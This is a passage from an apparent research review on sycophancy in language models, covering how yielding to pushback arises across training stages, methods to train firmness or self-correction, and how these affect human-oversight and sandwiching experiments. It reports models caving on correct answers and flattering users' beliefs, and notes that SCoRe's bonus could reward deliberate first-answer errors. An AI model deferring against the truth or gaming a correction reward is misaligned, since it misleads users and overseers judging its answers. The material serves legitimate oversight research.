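In most lineages, models yielded to pushback before post-training began, but the behaviour appeared at different points. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, a late phase of pretraining in which the developers added instruction-style data. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first measured checkpoint. In Apertus v1 8B, the effect stayed low throughout pretraining, ending at 10 points, and rose to 27 points with supervised fine-tuning. Its pretraining data also included instruction-style text, so such text alone does not explain the jump in OLMo-3.

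Post-training then raised the average in some models and lowered it in others. The developers trained two versions of OLMo-3 7B from the same base, an Instruct version that yielded less than the base and a Think version that yielded more. Both stayed within about 15 points of the base. Across 29 lineages, the median absolute change between the base model and the release was 11 points. In most of these lineages, then, post-training adjusted an existing tendency.

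Huang and Cai can tell when the average changes but not which part of training causes the change, because the data, the training objective and the length of training all change together. The OLMo-3 jump also depends on a plain format that labels speakers "User" and "Assistant". The early checkpoints failed a basic comprehension test in the released model's chat format.

### Which questions they yield on

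Two models can yield equally often but on different questions. Hermes-3 and Meta's Instruct model both come from the Llama-3.1 8B base. On the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised Hermes-3's probability of changing its verdict from 12% to 94%, and raised that of Meta's model from 49% to 60%.

To compare such patterns over all 240 accounts, Huang and Cai ask how well one checkpoint predicts the released model's response to pressure on each account. Two checkpoints could look alike merely because both waver on the same accounts without any pressure. The researchers therefore predict the released model's pattern first from the earlier checkpoint's unpressured answers alone, and then from those answers plus its response to pressure. Their score is the share of the remaining error that the second step removes:

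*I* = 1 − (squared error with both) / (squared error with unpressured answers only)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the earlier checkpoint's response to pressure adds nothing. A slightly negative score means that it made the prediction worse. For Tülu-3 8B, another model trained from the Llama-3.1 8B base, the scores were:

| Source of the prediction | Opposing opinion | Bare challenge |
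|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B base | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Tülu-3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Tülu-3 8B after preference training | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Best sibling (Meta's Instruct model) | 0.19 | 0.01 |

For opposing opinions, Tülu-3's own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, and the sibling removed 19%. The first figure is high partly because only one stage of reinforcement learning separates that checkpoint from the release. The rise from 44% to 85% is more informative, because it suggests that preference training may change the average little but still determine much of where a model yields.

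How much of a model's response to pushback forms during supervised fine-tuning depends on the training recipe. The Think version of OLMo-3 7B already had a score of 0.92 for opposing opinions after supervised fine-tuning, which left little for preference training to add, while OLMo-2 32B acquired most of its pattern during reinforcement learning. The stage can also differ by type of pushback within one model's training. The Instruct version of OLMo-3 7B acquired its pattern for opinions mainly during preference training and its pattern for bare challenges mainly during fine-tuning.

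Five experimental versions of OLMo-3 7B went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning. For these versions, the base model scored between 0.33 and 0.94 over all the remarks tested, far above base models whose descendants had gone through supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning therefore seems to disrupt the base model's pattern, which reinforcement learning alone often does not do.

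### Harmful and beneficial changes at each stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* tests the common explanation more directly, using questions with known answers. It runs three benchmarks on every checkpoint of three models whose developers publish one from each training stage (SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B). One benchmark is an adapted version of SycEval with 500 mathematics and 500 medical questions. The other two measure agreement with a user's opinions and excessive validation in personal advice.

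In the SycEval part, GPT-5.5 wrote rebuttals that always named an answer, with support ranging from a flat assertion to an invented citation. The rebuttal argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong. Each rebuttal appeared both after the model's answer and, in a separate conversation, before the question. These rates therefore mix giving in to an objection with following a hint, and they combine objections that Gupta and colleagues found to have different effects.

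Each cell below gives the share of right answers that became wrong, followed by the share of wrong answers that became right, in percent.

| Model and subject | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, mathematics | 65.6 / 83.7 | 37.0 / 47.9 | 30.7 / 40.5 | 25.2 / 48.9 |
| SmolLM3, medicine | 66.1 / 66.2 | 86.0 / 85.5 | 83.5 / 82.1 | 80.2 / 85.9 |
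| OLMo 3, mathematics | 76.8 / 72.2 | 46.9 / 38.1 | 53.5 / 40.4 | 60.6 / 37.8 |
| OLMo 3, medicine | 84.1 / 62.6 | 86.7 / 85.3 | 82.2 / 77.0 | 81.6 / 80.0 |
| Tülu 3, mathematics | 54.6 / 66.9 | 27.6 / 43.3 | 23.0 / 73.5 | 24.6 / 62.3 |
| Tülu 3, medicine | 61.2 / 61.0 | 79.6 / 84.7 | 69.9 / 82.4 | 71.9 / 84.5 |

With the subjects combined, harmful changes were less common after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model in all three families. In mathematics, harmful and beneficial changes both fell sharply, as they would if the models had simply become more reluctant to change. In medicine, however, beneficial changes rose in all three families, and harmful ones rose clearly in two. An experimenter comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version could therefore report more stubbornness or more compliance, depending on the subject.

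Preference training lowered the combined rate of harmful changes in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 but raised it by 3.3 points in OLMo 3, which is not what the common explanation predicts. The clearest improvement in the table came at this stage, after which Tülu 3 corrected far more of its mathematical errors and abandoned slightly fewer right answers. The last stage of OLMo 3's training rewarded answers that a program can check, yet the rate of harmful changes in mathematics rose from 53.5% to 60.6%.

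In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine pairings of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 points. Before preference training, the fine-tuned checkpoints already had at least 92% of their final sycophancy scores. The paper therefore attributes most of the sycophancy to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

The base-model figures only weakly support the pretraining half of that claim. Base models often produced malformed replies, which the researchers had to filter out, and the tests had no neutral remark to show how often a model would have changed its answer anyway. That rate can be high, since Huang and Cai measured 46% in an early OLMo-3 checkpoint. Checkpoints also differ in which questions they initially answer correctly, so some of the change between checkpoints may come from the questions, a problem that planted answers avoid.

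The researchers also looked for the cause in the training data. They identified a direction in each model's internal activations that distinguished agreeing with a user from disagreeing, and measured how strongly samples of training text activated it. Average activation was broadly similar for fine-tuning and preference data, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. Some of the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 data that activated the direction most strongly consisted of arithmetic problems about invented people. The direction may therefore capture more than sycophancy, and the researchers do not treat these measurements as proof of a cause.

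Human preferences could also have influenced the models before the preference stage, because frontier models that had been through preference training generated a sizable portion of the fine-tuning examples. The results support only the claim that the preference stage in these three pipelines added little to average sycophancy, and they don't rule out human preferences as a cause.

### Size and instruction tuning

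The same kind of post-training can also have different effects on small and large models. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), by De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, is designed to separate the effect of size from that of instruction tuning. It compares base and instruction-tuned models from six families on matched questions in a fixed format, so that changes in wording are not mistaken for effects of size. The user's suggestion comes before the model answers, so the study measures resistance to a hint rather than defence of an earlier answer. The only comparison available for all six families is between the base and instruction-tuned models, which cannot separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training.

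The factual claims in Huang and Cai's study suggest that size and tuning interact. With each model's own chat format, an opposing opinion had these effects, in percentage points:

| Model | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 base | 13 | 23 |
| Tülu-3 | 23 | 15 |
| Meta's Instruct model | 37 | 11 |
| Hermes-3 | 31 | 26 |

Post-training made all three small models yield to pushback more often, but it made two of the three large ones yield less often. A researcher who ran a pilot on Meta's 8-billion-parameter model would overestimate the larger version's rate of yielding by more than a factor of three. These figures include changes toward the correct answer, so they don't show that the large models became more accurate under pressure.

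### Why the studies disagree about base models

Yao and colleagues measured 13 checkpoints from five lineages. The base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained checkpoint did so to some extent. Huang and Cai, by contrast, found that most of their base models yielded.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences between the tests. As Huang and Cai describe it, the other study examined whether a model gives up its own correct answer after a bare challenge. Their main measure instead uses a planted verdict and an opinion that names the alternative. In OLMo-3 7B, after 2,000 steps of mid-training, an opposing opinion had an effect of 59 points, while bare challenges had an effect of −3 points, which rose to 17 over the next 2,000 steps. A model can learn to repeat a verdict from the user's message before it learns to treat "Are you sure?"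 as a reason to change. It may also abandon a planted answer more easily than one it produced itself. No study has yet varied both the source of the answer and the type of challenge on the same checkpoints, so it isn't clear whether these differences explain all of the disagreement.

The high base-model rates in *Don't Blame The Preferences* are consistent with this interpretation, because every rebuttal in that paper named an answer. All three studies also find that models with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training yield to pushback, so preference training is unlikely to be the origin of this behavior.

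Yao and colleagues found that most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones when the objection named an alternative. If such a model changes its answer after a critic proposes another, an overseer can infer little about whether the model had doubts.

### Applying one model's results to another

Two models can yield to pushback by similar amounts on average and still respond differently to particular remarks. On factual claims, the OLMo-3 32B base, Instruct and Think versions yielded to an opposing opinion by an average of 25, 29 and 25 points, respectively. But across all the remarks tested, using the base model's pattern to predict the Think version's removed only 12% of the remaining error. Using the Instruct version's pattern removed 20%, and using that of the Think version's preference-stage checkpoint removed 93%. The Instruct figure was low even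 though the developers started that version from a fine-tuned Think checkpoint, so the two released versions share some post-training.

A sibling model still provides some information. Huang and Cai listed the fifth of moral accounts on which Tülu-3 70B yielded most, then tried to identify the same accounts using other models. The list from its own preference-stage checkpoint was 90% correct and the list from a sibling model was 50% correct, compared with 20% for a random choice.

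The cave and correction rates from a critique-and-revision experiment therefore apply only to the checkpoint tested. Suppose a trial finds that when a model changes its answer, the original was usually wrong. A sibling model might change just as many answers, but mostly ones that were right. An overseer who relied on the trial to judge the sibling would then reject good answers.

The same product name can refer to different checkpoints. Willison (2025) notes that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. A researcher who tested it in ChatGPT in mid-April 2025 and repeated the trial on 27 April could have tested two models that respond differently to the same user.

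## Training models to hold firm or correct themselves

Most of the changes described so far were side effects of training for other purposes. Researchers have also trained models specifically to resist pushback, to repair their own errors, or to accept good arguments and reject bad ones. This training changes the cave rate and the correction rate, so it can change the result of an oversight experiment even if the overseer behaves as before.

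### Training against giving way

In an early attempt, Wei, Huang and colleagues (*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, 2023) fine-tuned Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models with 8 to 540 billion parameters, on invented conversations. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets, such as film reviews marked as positive or negative, into true or false claims. In each conversation, a professor agreed or disagreed with a claim, and the model had to give its own view. The correct reply depended only on whether the claim was true, regardless of the professor's opinion.

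Wei and colleagues first asked each model about the claims without the professor's opinion and dropped the claims it got wrong. They reasoned that a model can't learn to separate truth from opinion on a claim it can't already judge correctly. Without this filter, the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically after training.

The trained models repeated a user's view on political and philosophical questions 4.7% to 10.0% less often, depending on their size. The effect was larger on absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before training, the models rejected these sums when no user gave an opinion, but tended to accept them when a user did. After training, the larger models rejected nearly all of them either way, while the smallest accepted them all.

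Like other one-sided tests, the addition test can't show whether training also made the model more likely to ignore users who are right, because the user is always wrong. Training on this data rewards ignoring users, since the professor's opinion is unrelated to the truth and the filter leaves only claims that the model can already judge. The filter removes the cases in which a model might benefit from listening to someone who knows more.

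Wei and colleagues added their data in a short extra stage of 1,000 training steps. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that sycophancy was largely in place by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and it argues for changing how data is chosen, starting with pretraining.

### Training for self-correction

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to teach models to correct their own errors without a critic. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a mathematics problem, then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked for a corrected version. They used the same wording whether the solution was right or wrong.

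The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning. STaR trains the model on conversations in which it corrected an error, while Pair-SFT uses artificial conversations that place a right solution after a wrong one. Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning. The paper reports its figures as shares of all problems. The cave rates below are those figures divided by the share of first answers that were right, and the correction rates are divided by the share that were wrong.

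| Training | First answers right (%) | Right after revision (%) | Cave rate (%) | Correction rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 30.0 | 9.7 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 35.4 | 12.1 |
| STaR, with added examples of right answers kept | 53.6 | 54.0 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 6.9 | 11.3 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 14.5 |

Training only on successful corrections made the model slightly better at correcting wrong answers and slightly worse at keeping right ones. Adding examples of right answers that stayed right cut the rate at which the model abandoned right answers to 4.1%, but it also halved the correction rate. When the researchers added such examples to Pair-SFT, no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

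Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar problem. A model can score equally well by correcting a wrong first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. In training, the model learned to get the first answer right and soon stopped changing its answers.

SCoRe works against this in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for a correct second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

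bonus = *α* × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and *α* is a positive number, ideally above 1. If *α* is 2, the second answer gets 3 points if it corrects a wrong first answer, gets 1 if it keeps a right one, and loses 2 if it changes a right one to a wrong one.

Most of SCoRe's benefit in mathematics came from preventing harmful changes. On the 500 test problems, the original model corrected 23 wrong answers and changed 79 right ones to wrong ones. The trained model corrected 29 and changed seven to wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming tasks and tested it on another, HumanEval. The balance was different there, with the correction rate rising from 17.1% to 31.9% and the cave rate falling from 9.1% to 5.7%.

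The bonus could reward a model for making mistakes that it can later fix. With *α* at 2, a wrong first answer followed by a right one earns 3 points, whereas two right answers earn 2. The mathematics results show no sign of this problem, because first-answer accuracy rose by 7.4 percentage points. On HumanEval it fell by 1.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Anyone using such a model in an oversight experiment should check that its first answers have not become worse, since deliberate errors would make any critic look effective.

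SCoRe also passed a comparison at equal compute, a test that many earlier critique methods had failed. With 32 solutions per problem, majority voting among independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Using half of the 32 as first solutions and half as revisions of them raised it by 10.5 points.

After SCoRe training, an instruction containing no information about the answer raised accuracy by 4.4 points in mathematics and 12.2 in programming. A critic working with these models would have to produce larger gains to show that its comments helped. The same instruction lowered the original mathematics model's accuracy by 11.2 points, so a critic whose comments left accuracy unchanged would have looked helpful by comparison.

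### Training for balanced persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on arguments between two other models. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B first answered a trivia question independently and then discussed it for up to four turns. At each turn the researchers generated several alternative replies, creating a tree of possible conversations. Some replies used logic, emotion or claims of credibility to persuade, while others accepted or resisted the other model's last message.

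Each reply earned a point if it contained the right answer, and it also received all the points earned by the replies that followed from it. A reply that only said "I disagree" could therefore score well if it led the conversation to the right answer. The researchers paired replies to the same message, kept pairs whose answers differed, and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring reply. For the balanced version, they used equal numbers of examples where the model should resist and where it should give way. For comparison, they also trained models on only one kind of example.

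They tested the models on new conversations of the same type. In half, the model's answer so far was right and the other side argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the model's answer was wrong and the other side argued for the right one. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model ended with the right answer.

| Model | Case | Original | Trained only to resist | Balanced training |
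|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Should resist | 25.3 | 64.7 | 53.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Should accept | 65.6 | 22.4 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Should resist | 27.1 | 54.7 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Should accept | 59.2 | 19.4 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Should resist | 54.5 | 50.7 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Should accept | 61.5 | 13.7 | 68.7 |

Training only to resist made all three models reject most correct arguments, and it did not make the largest one more resistant. Balanced training made the largest model better at both resisting incorrect arguments and accepting correct ones. It made the 8-billion-parameter Llama much more resistant and no less willing to accept corrections. Mistral became less willing to accept them, but results varied enough between training runs that this loss is uncertain.

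Simply challenging the model's answers would not have revealed the damage from one-sided training. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues told each version of the 70-billion-parameter model "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the original's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The version trained only to resist lost 0.4 points, but it started at 43.9%, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. The balanced version started at 73.2% and finished at 73.4%.

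The researchers also examined how the balanced 8-billion-parameter model decided when to change its answer. They tried to predict its decisions from several measurements, including how confident each side sounded and whether the proposed answer was correct. Only the probabilities that the model assigned to the two answers mattered significantly, and these alone predicted 95.9% of its decisions. The model seems to have learned to treat an objection as a candidate answer, compare it with its own and choose the more plausible one.

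This is sensible, but in an oversight experiment it makes the effect of a critic's argument harder to separate from the effect of the answer the critic names. If the model finds the right answer implausible, it may reject a sound critique. The researchers did not measure the arguments' quality separately, so their analysis does not show how much a better argument would have helped.

Balanced training also improved how a strong model worked with a weaker one. When the original 70-billion-parameter Llama discussed trivia questions with the 8-billion-parameter version, the team's accuracy depended heavily on which model answered first. If the stronger model went first, the weaker one often persuaded it to abandon right answers. Balanced training of the stronger model removed most of this effect and raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. Whether an oversight protocol with a weak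 critic looks harmful may therefore depend on how the stronger model was trained.

### Whether resistance costs correction

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, make the broadest case that there is a tradeoff between holding firm and correcting errors. They tested instructions rather than training. Each of 23 open models first answered a question alone and was then told that several other models had unanimously given a different answer. The peers' answers were scripted to be wrong when the model had been right, and right when it had been wrong. Resistance is the share of right answers that a model keeps, and receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrects.

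Five instructions designed to reduce conformity, each requiring an immediate answer, all raised resistance but lowered receptivity. When the two measures were plotted against each other, the instructions' averages and the result without any instruction fell close to a straight line on each of three tests (*R*² between 0.80 and 0.90, where 1 is a perfect fit). On MMLU, the strongest published method raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Hussain and Nielbo wrote one instruction to avoid this trade-off, telling the model to judge the answers on their merits and to change its answer only for a reason it could name. This instruction raised resistance by 4.9 points but still lowered receptivity by 10.7.

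In signal-detection terms, instructions like these mostly raise the threshold for changing an answer. Sensitivity, estimated roughly from the average rates on MMLU, is about 0.9 without instructions and 0.8 with the strongest published method. If peers challenged right and wrong answers equally often, gaining 7.9 points of resistance while losing 15.3 points of receptivity would still raise final accuracy whenever more than 66% of first answers were correct.

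The trade-off is unsurprising in this design, because the peers gave no reasons, so the model could only use its own knowledge to tell a right peer from a wrong one. Reasoning helped it do this on MMLU subjects whose answers can be derived, such as mathematics and physics. When Hussain and Nielbo told models to work through the question before answering, resistance on these subjects rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6, and sensitivity rose from about 0.9 to 1.4. The uncertainty range for the receptivity gain extended down to 0.4 points, and the researchers divided the subjects after noticing the pattern. But a rater who did not know about the study classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

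Reasoning had no clear effect on subjects that depend on recall. On the difficult science test GPQA, it raised resistance by 4.7 points and lowered receptivity by 10.0, much like the other methods. GPQA answers can be derived too, but these models averaged only 36.9% and rarely completed a correct derivation. So the exception to the trade-off disappears on the hard questions where people most need scalable oversight, unless the overseer supplies information that the model lacks.

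Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested training on four open models with three to eight billion parameters. To measure caving, they disputed a model's right answers by naming a wrong one and asking "Are you sure?" To measure correction, they waited until a model answered wrongly, then gave it a reference note supporting the right answer. They then used preference optimisation to train each model to keep right answers under pressure, to accept good evidence, or to do both.

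For Llama-3.1-8B, training changed the two rates as follows, in percentage points:

| Test | Firmness training: caving | Firmness training: correction | Joint training: caving | Joint training: correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (true or false claims) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
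| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Firmness training sharply reduced correction on two of the tests, but on PopQA it improved both firmness and correction. Across all four models, it reduced caving in 12 of 16 combinations of model and test. In nine of those 12, it also made the model less responsive to evidence, either when the note stood alone or when the user presented its contents as a personal opinion. Qwen3-8B, which caved less than the other models before training, caved more on all four tests afterwards.

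After joint training, caving fell and correction rose in nine of the 16 combinations with both ways of presenting the evidence. The other seven showed some trade-off. On AQuA, for example, Llama caved more. Supervised fine-tuning on the same examples gave similar results.

Ma and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models and found that, on TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to caving were also among the top 50 for correction. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* likewise found that components behind deference to users help models use new information in general. This overlap makes a trade-off plausible. However, both behaviours involve reading a message and replacing an answer, so some overlap would exist even if a model judged every message perfectly.

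Another part of the internal evidence is weaker. Ma and colleagues report that pressure and evidence change a model's activations in similar directions on average, with cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84, where 1 means the same direction. Both averages include the effect of receiving any second message, which may account for some of the similarity. *Room to Reconsider* withdrew a similar measurement of 0.785 after finding that shuffled labels produced values between 0.6 and 0.9. Its steering results suggest a trade-off, but its results with long replies suggest otherwise.

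For oversight, the main gap in the study by Ma and colleagues is that the reference notes are never misleading. A model that accepted anything resembling a reference note would get a perfect correction score. Real critics also write detailed, confident critiques that are wrong, and a model should reject those when its first answer was right. The balanced-persuasion study comes closer to testing this, since speakers made arguments both when they were right and when they were wrong.

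The results don't support a fixed trade-off between resistance and correction. The trade-off appears when a prompt or training set mainly encourages a model either to keep its answers or to change them. Both behaviours can improve when the model has some means of telling right answers from wrong ones, such as a derivation it can complete or a useful sense of which answer is more plausible, and when training rewards both keeping and changing answers. The evidence for this comes from open models with at most 70 billion parameters and from Gemini models released by 2024, so the balance may be different in current frontier models.

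### The same overseer with three models

Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 two-option answers, of which 700 are right. The overseer objects to 60% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, which makes 180 justified objections and 210 mistaken ones. The cave and correction rates apply only to the challenged answers, and the model does not change the others.

The developers then retrain the model in one of two ways. Indiscriminate firmness training reduces both rates, and selective training reduces only the cave rate. First-answer accuracy stays at 70%, and the overseer makes the same objections each time.

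| Model | Cave rate | Correction rate | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired | Final accuracy | Apparent benefit of oversight (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.70 | 63 | 126 | 0.763 | 6.3 |
| After firmness training | 0.05 | 0.20 | 10.5 | 36 | 0.726 | 2.6 |
| After selective training | 0.05 | 0.70 | 10.5 | 126 | 0.816 | 11.6 |

With the firm model, a researcher might conclude that the overseer adds little and drop a useful method. With the selectively trained model, the same overseer appears almost twice as valuable as with the original model. If the researcher had also introduced a new interface or a training course for overseers between the two trials, the extra 5.3 points would appear to come from that change.

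Training also changes what the overseer learns when the model repeats an answer after being challenged. The repeated answer has a 73% chance of being right with the original model, 58% after firmness training and 79% after selective training.

A better-trained model is a legitimate part of an oversight protocol, so its effect counts when a researcher makes a claim about the whole system. A company that plans to use this overseer with the selectively trained model can expect 81.6% accuracy on similar questions, and it makes no difference to users whether the improvement came from the person or the model. But the improvement doesn't show that the overseer has become better at finding errors, because the overseer found the same errors and raised the same false alarms in all three cases.

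Suppose that someone who can't judge the answers at all objects to 390 of them at random. On average, 273 of those answers will be right and 117 wrong. The original model changes as many right answers to wrong ones as wrong answers to right ones, so its accuracy stays the same. The selectively trained model's accuracy rises by 6.8 points, more than the original model gained from the real overseer.

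The overseer's advantage over random objections is

*a*(1 − *a*)(*h* − *f*)(*c* + *k*)

where *a* is first-answer accuracy, *h* is the share of wrong answers that the overseer challenges and *f* is the share of right answers that the overseer challenges. Only *h* and *f* describe the overseer. Their difference is 0.30 in every row of the table, but the advantage is 6.3 points with the original model, 1.6 with the firm one and 4.7 with the selectively trained one. Selective training therefore raises the apparent benefit of oversight from 6.3 to 11.6 points while reducing the part that comes from the overseer's judgement by a quarter.

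## What the human overseer contributes to the score

Researchers who study real overseers have to use the joint score of the person and the model to infer how well the person spots errors. That score can be high for reasons that have little to do with oversight. The model may be right so often that a person who accepts every answer does well, or the person may already know some of the answers. Either way, the person doesn't need to notice an error in an answer they couldn't have produced themselves.

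A joint score should first be compared with the deference baseline, the score an overseer would get by always accepting the model's answer. If a model is right on 75% of questions, an overseer who accepts every answer without reading it scores 75%.

### People with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran an early, simplified test of sandwiching with two sets of four-option questions. One set came from MMLU. The other, QuALITY, asked about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes for each QuALITY question, so they had to rely on the assistant, which received the whole story.

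The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF. Participants were warned in the instructions that the assistant would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right if they just asked it for the answers. They could press a reset button to clear the assistant's memory of the conversation and start again.

Five people worked on each of the two question sets, answering 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues dropped one person from each group because those two scored 84% and 89% unaided, well above the other participants and the model. They had a reason to do this, since sandwiching requires overseers who know less than the model, but they acknowledge that it made cases where the assistant fails to help harder to observe.

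| Condition | MMLU accuracy (%) | QuALITY accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 written chains of reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, combining four people's answers | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Individuals with the assistant scored about 18 points above the deference baseline on both sets, and about 10 points above the model's best automatic result.

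Participants said that on MMLU they asked the assistant for definitions and single facts before the main question, so that a confident wrong answer would not influence them first. They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, with a reset between questions, and looked for inconsistencies. They reported learning to trust the assistant's facts more than its arithmetic or long arguments. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story for them.

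These are sensible ways to test a model, but participants also found that the assistant sometimes deferred to their misunderstandings. Someone who cross-examined it while holding a wrong belief could therefore have led it to agree, then taken that agreement as confirmation.

Access to the assistant raised participants' average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the method isn't reliable enough for high-stakes use, because people sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. They also note that participants, unlike real overseers, saw the correct answer after each question, and that multiple-choice questions resemble material the model had trained on.

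### Answering what you know and accepting the rest

Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants' questioning strategies contributed to the gains. *Confirmation bias* re-examines their transcripts and finds a simpler possible explanation, at least for MMLU. Participants sent an average of 4.52 messages in conversations that ended with a right answer and 5.60 in those that ended with a wrong one. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer, and accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages at all. Participants who used the reset button were also less likely to be right. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger assistant, the gap was wider, with an average of 3.61 messages for right answers and 5.80 for wrong ones. On QuALITY, the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy.

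The MMLU pattern is what one would expect if people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. A person and a model working this way can outperform either one alone without checking each other's answers.

A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose participants know the answers to some MMLU questions and guess among the four options on the rest. Their unaided accuracy of 57.2% then implies they know 43% of the answers. If they accept the model's answers to the other 57%, and 57.2% of those are right, they would score 75.6%, close to the 75.4% they actually scored.

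The close match is partly luck. Questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too, which would lower the prediction, and each condition had only 100 questions. But the calculation shows that the strategy could produce a gain of this size without anyone detecting an error. For QuALITY, the calculation predicts 72.0%, below the actual 76.8%. The strategy also makes less sense there, since participants had no time to read the story and could rarely know an answer in advance. Checking quotations may have helped them, though a five-point difference on 100 questions could be chance.

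The advantage of this strategy over the deference baseline is

*s*(*q* − *m*)

where *s* is the share of questions the person claims to know, *q* is the person's accuracy on those questions and *m* is the model's accuracy on them. If *s* is 0.43 and the person is always right, the advantage is 18 points when the model is right 57.2% of the time. It falls to about four points when the model reaches 90%, and to less than half a point at 99%. If people are right on only 95% of the questions they think they know, the strategy lowers the score once the model does better than that. On questions the person can't answer, it adds nothing however good or bad the model is, and those are the questions for which people need scalable oversight.

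The link between longer conversations and wrong answers doesn't prove that conversation did harm, because people talk longer about questions they find hard. Suppose participants send one message about each easy question and get 90% right, while on hard questions six messages raise their accuracy from 40% to 55%. Long conversations would then have lower accuracy than short ones even though they helped. Researchers could learn whether longer conversations help or harm by assigning their length at random. The significance tests also treat 399 conversations as independent, although four people were answering the same 100 questions. *Confirmation bias* claims only that the simple strategy may explain some of the gain.

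### When people know little about the subject

To remove the advantage of prior knowledge, the first study in *Confirmation bias* used questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two options. They had tested the model on the questions beforehand and chose each person's four so that the model had answered exactly three correctly. The deference baseline was therefore 75%.

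Participants first gave their own answer with a probability. They then talked to GPT-3.5 for a median of about seven minutes per question and gave a revised answer. The instructions included the questioning strategies that Bowman's participants had recommended.

Participants' unaided accuracy was 55%, close to guessing. After the conversations it was 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by adopting the model's earlier answers. Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered theirs correctly. But an overall accuracy of 71% implies that participants gave wrong answers to about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right.

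The researchers read the 72 conversations in which people had overcome a wrong answer:

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The model supported the right answer during the experiment | 20 |
| The participant found contradictions, pieced together the right answer, or both | 40 |
| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The participant seems to have entered the opposite of the intended answer | 4 |
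| The participant already knew the answer or consulted an outside source | 2 |

In the first 20 cases, the participant had no error to catch. The researchers had classified these questions by a single earlier answer from the model, which answered differently when people asked again. This is regression to the mean, and the model probably also defended wrong answers to some questions it had previously got right. A participant who always accepted the model's answer during the experiment might therefore have scored less than 75%. The paper also attributes the 75% to GPT-4 in one passage, although the participants talked to GPT-3.5. These problems make the four-point shortfall less certain than its significance test suggests.

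The 40 conversations in the second row are the best evidence of real oversight in this study. They make up 21% of the cases where the model was originally wrong. But the researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail with a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

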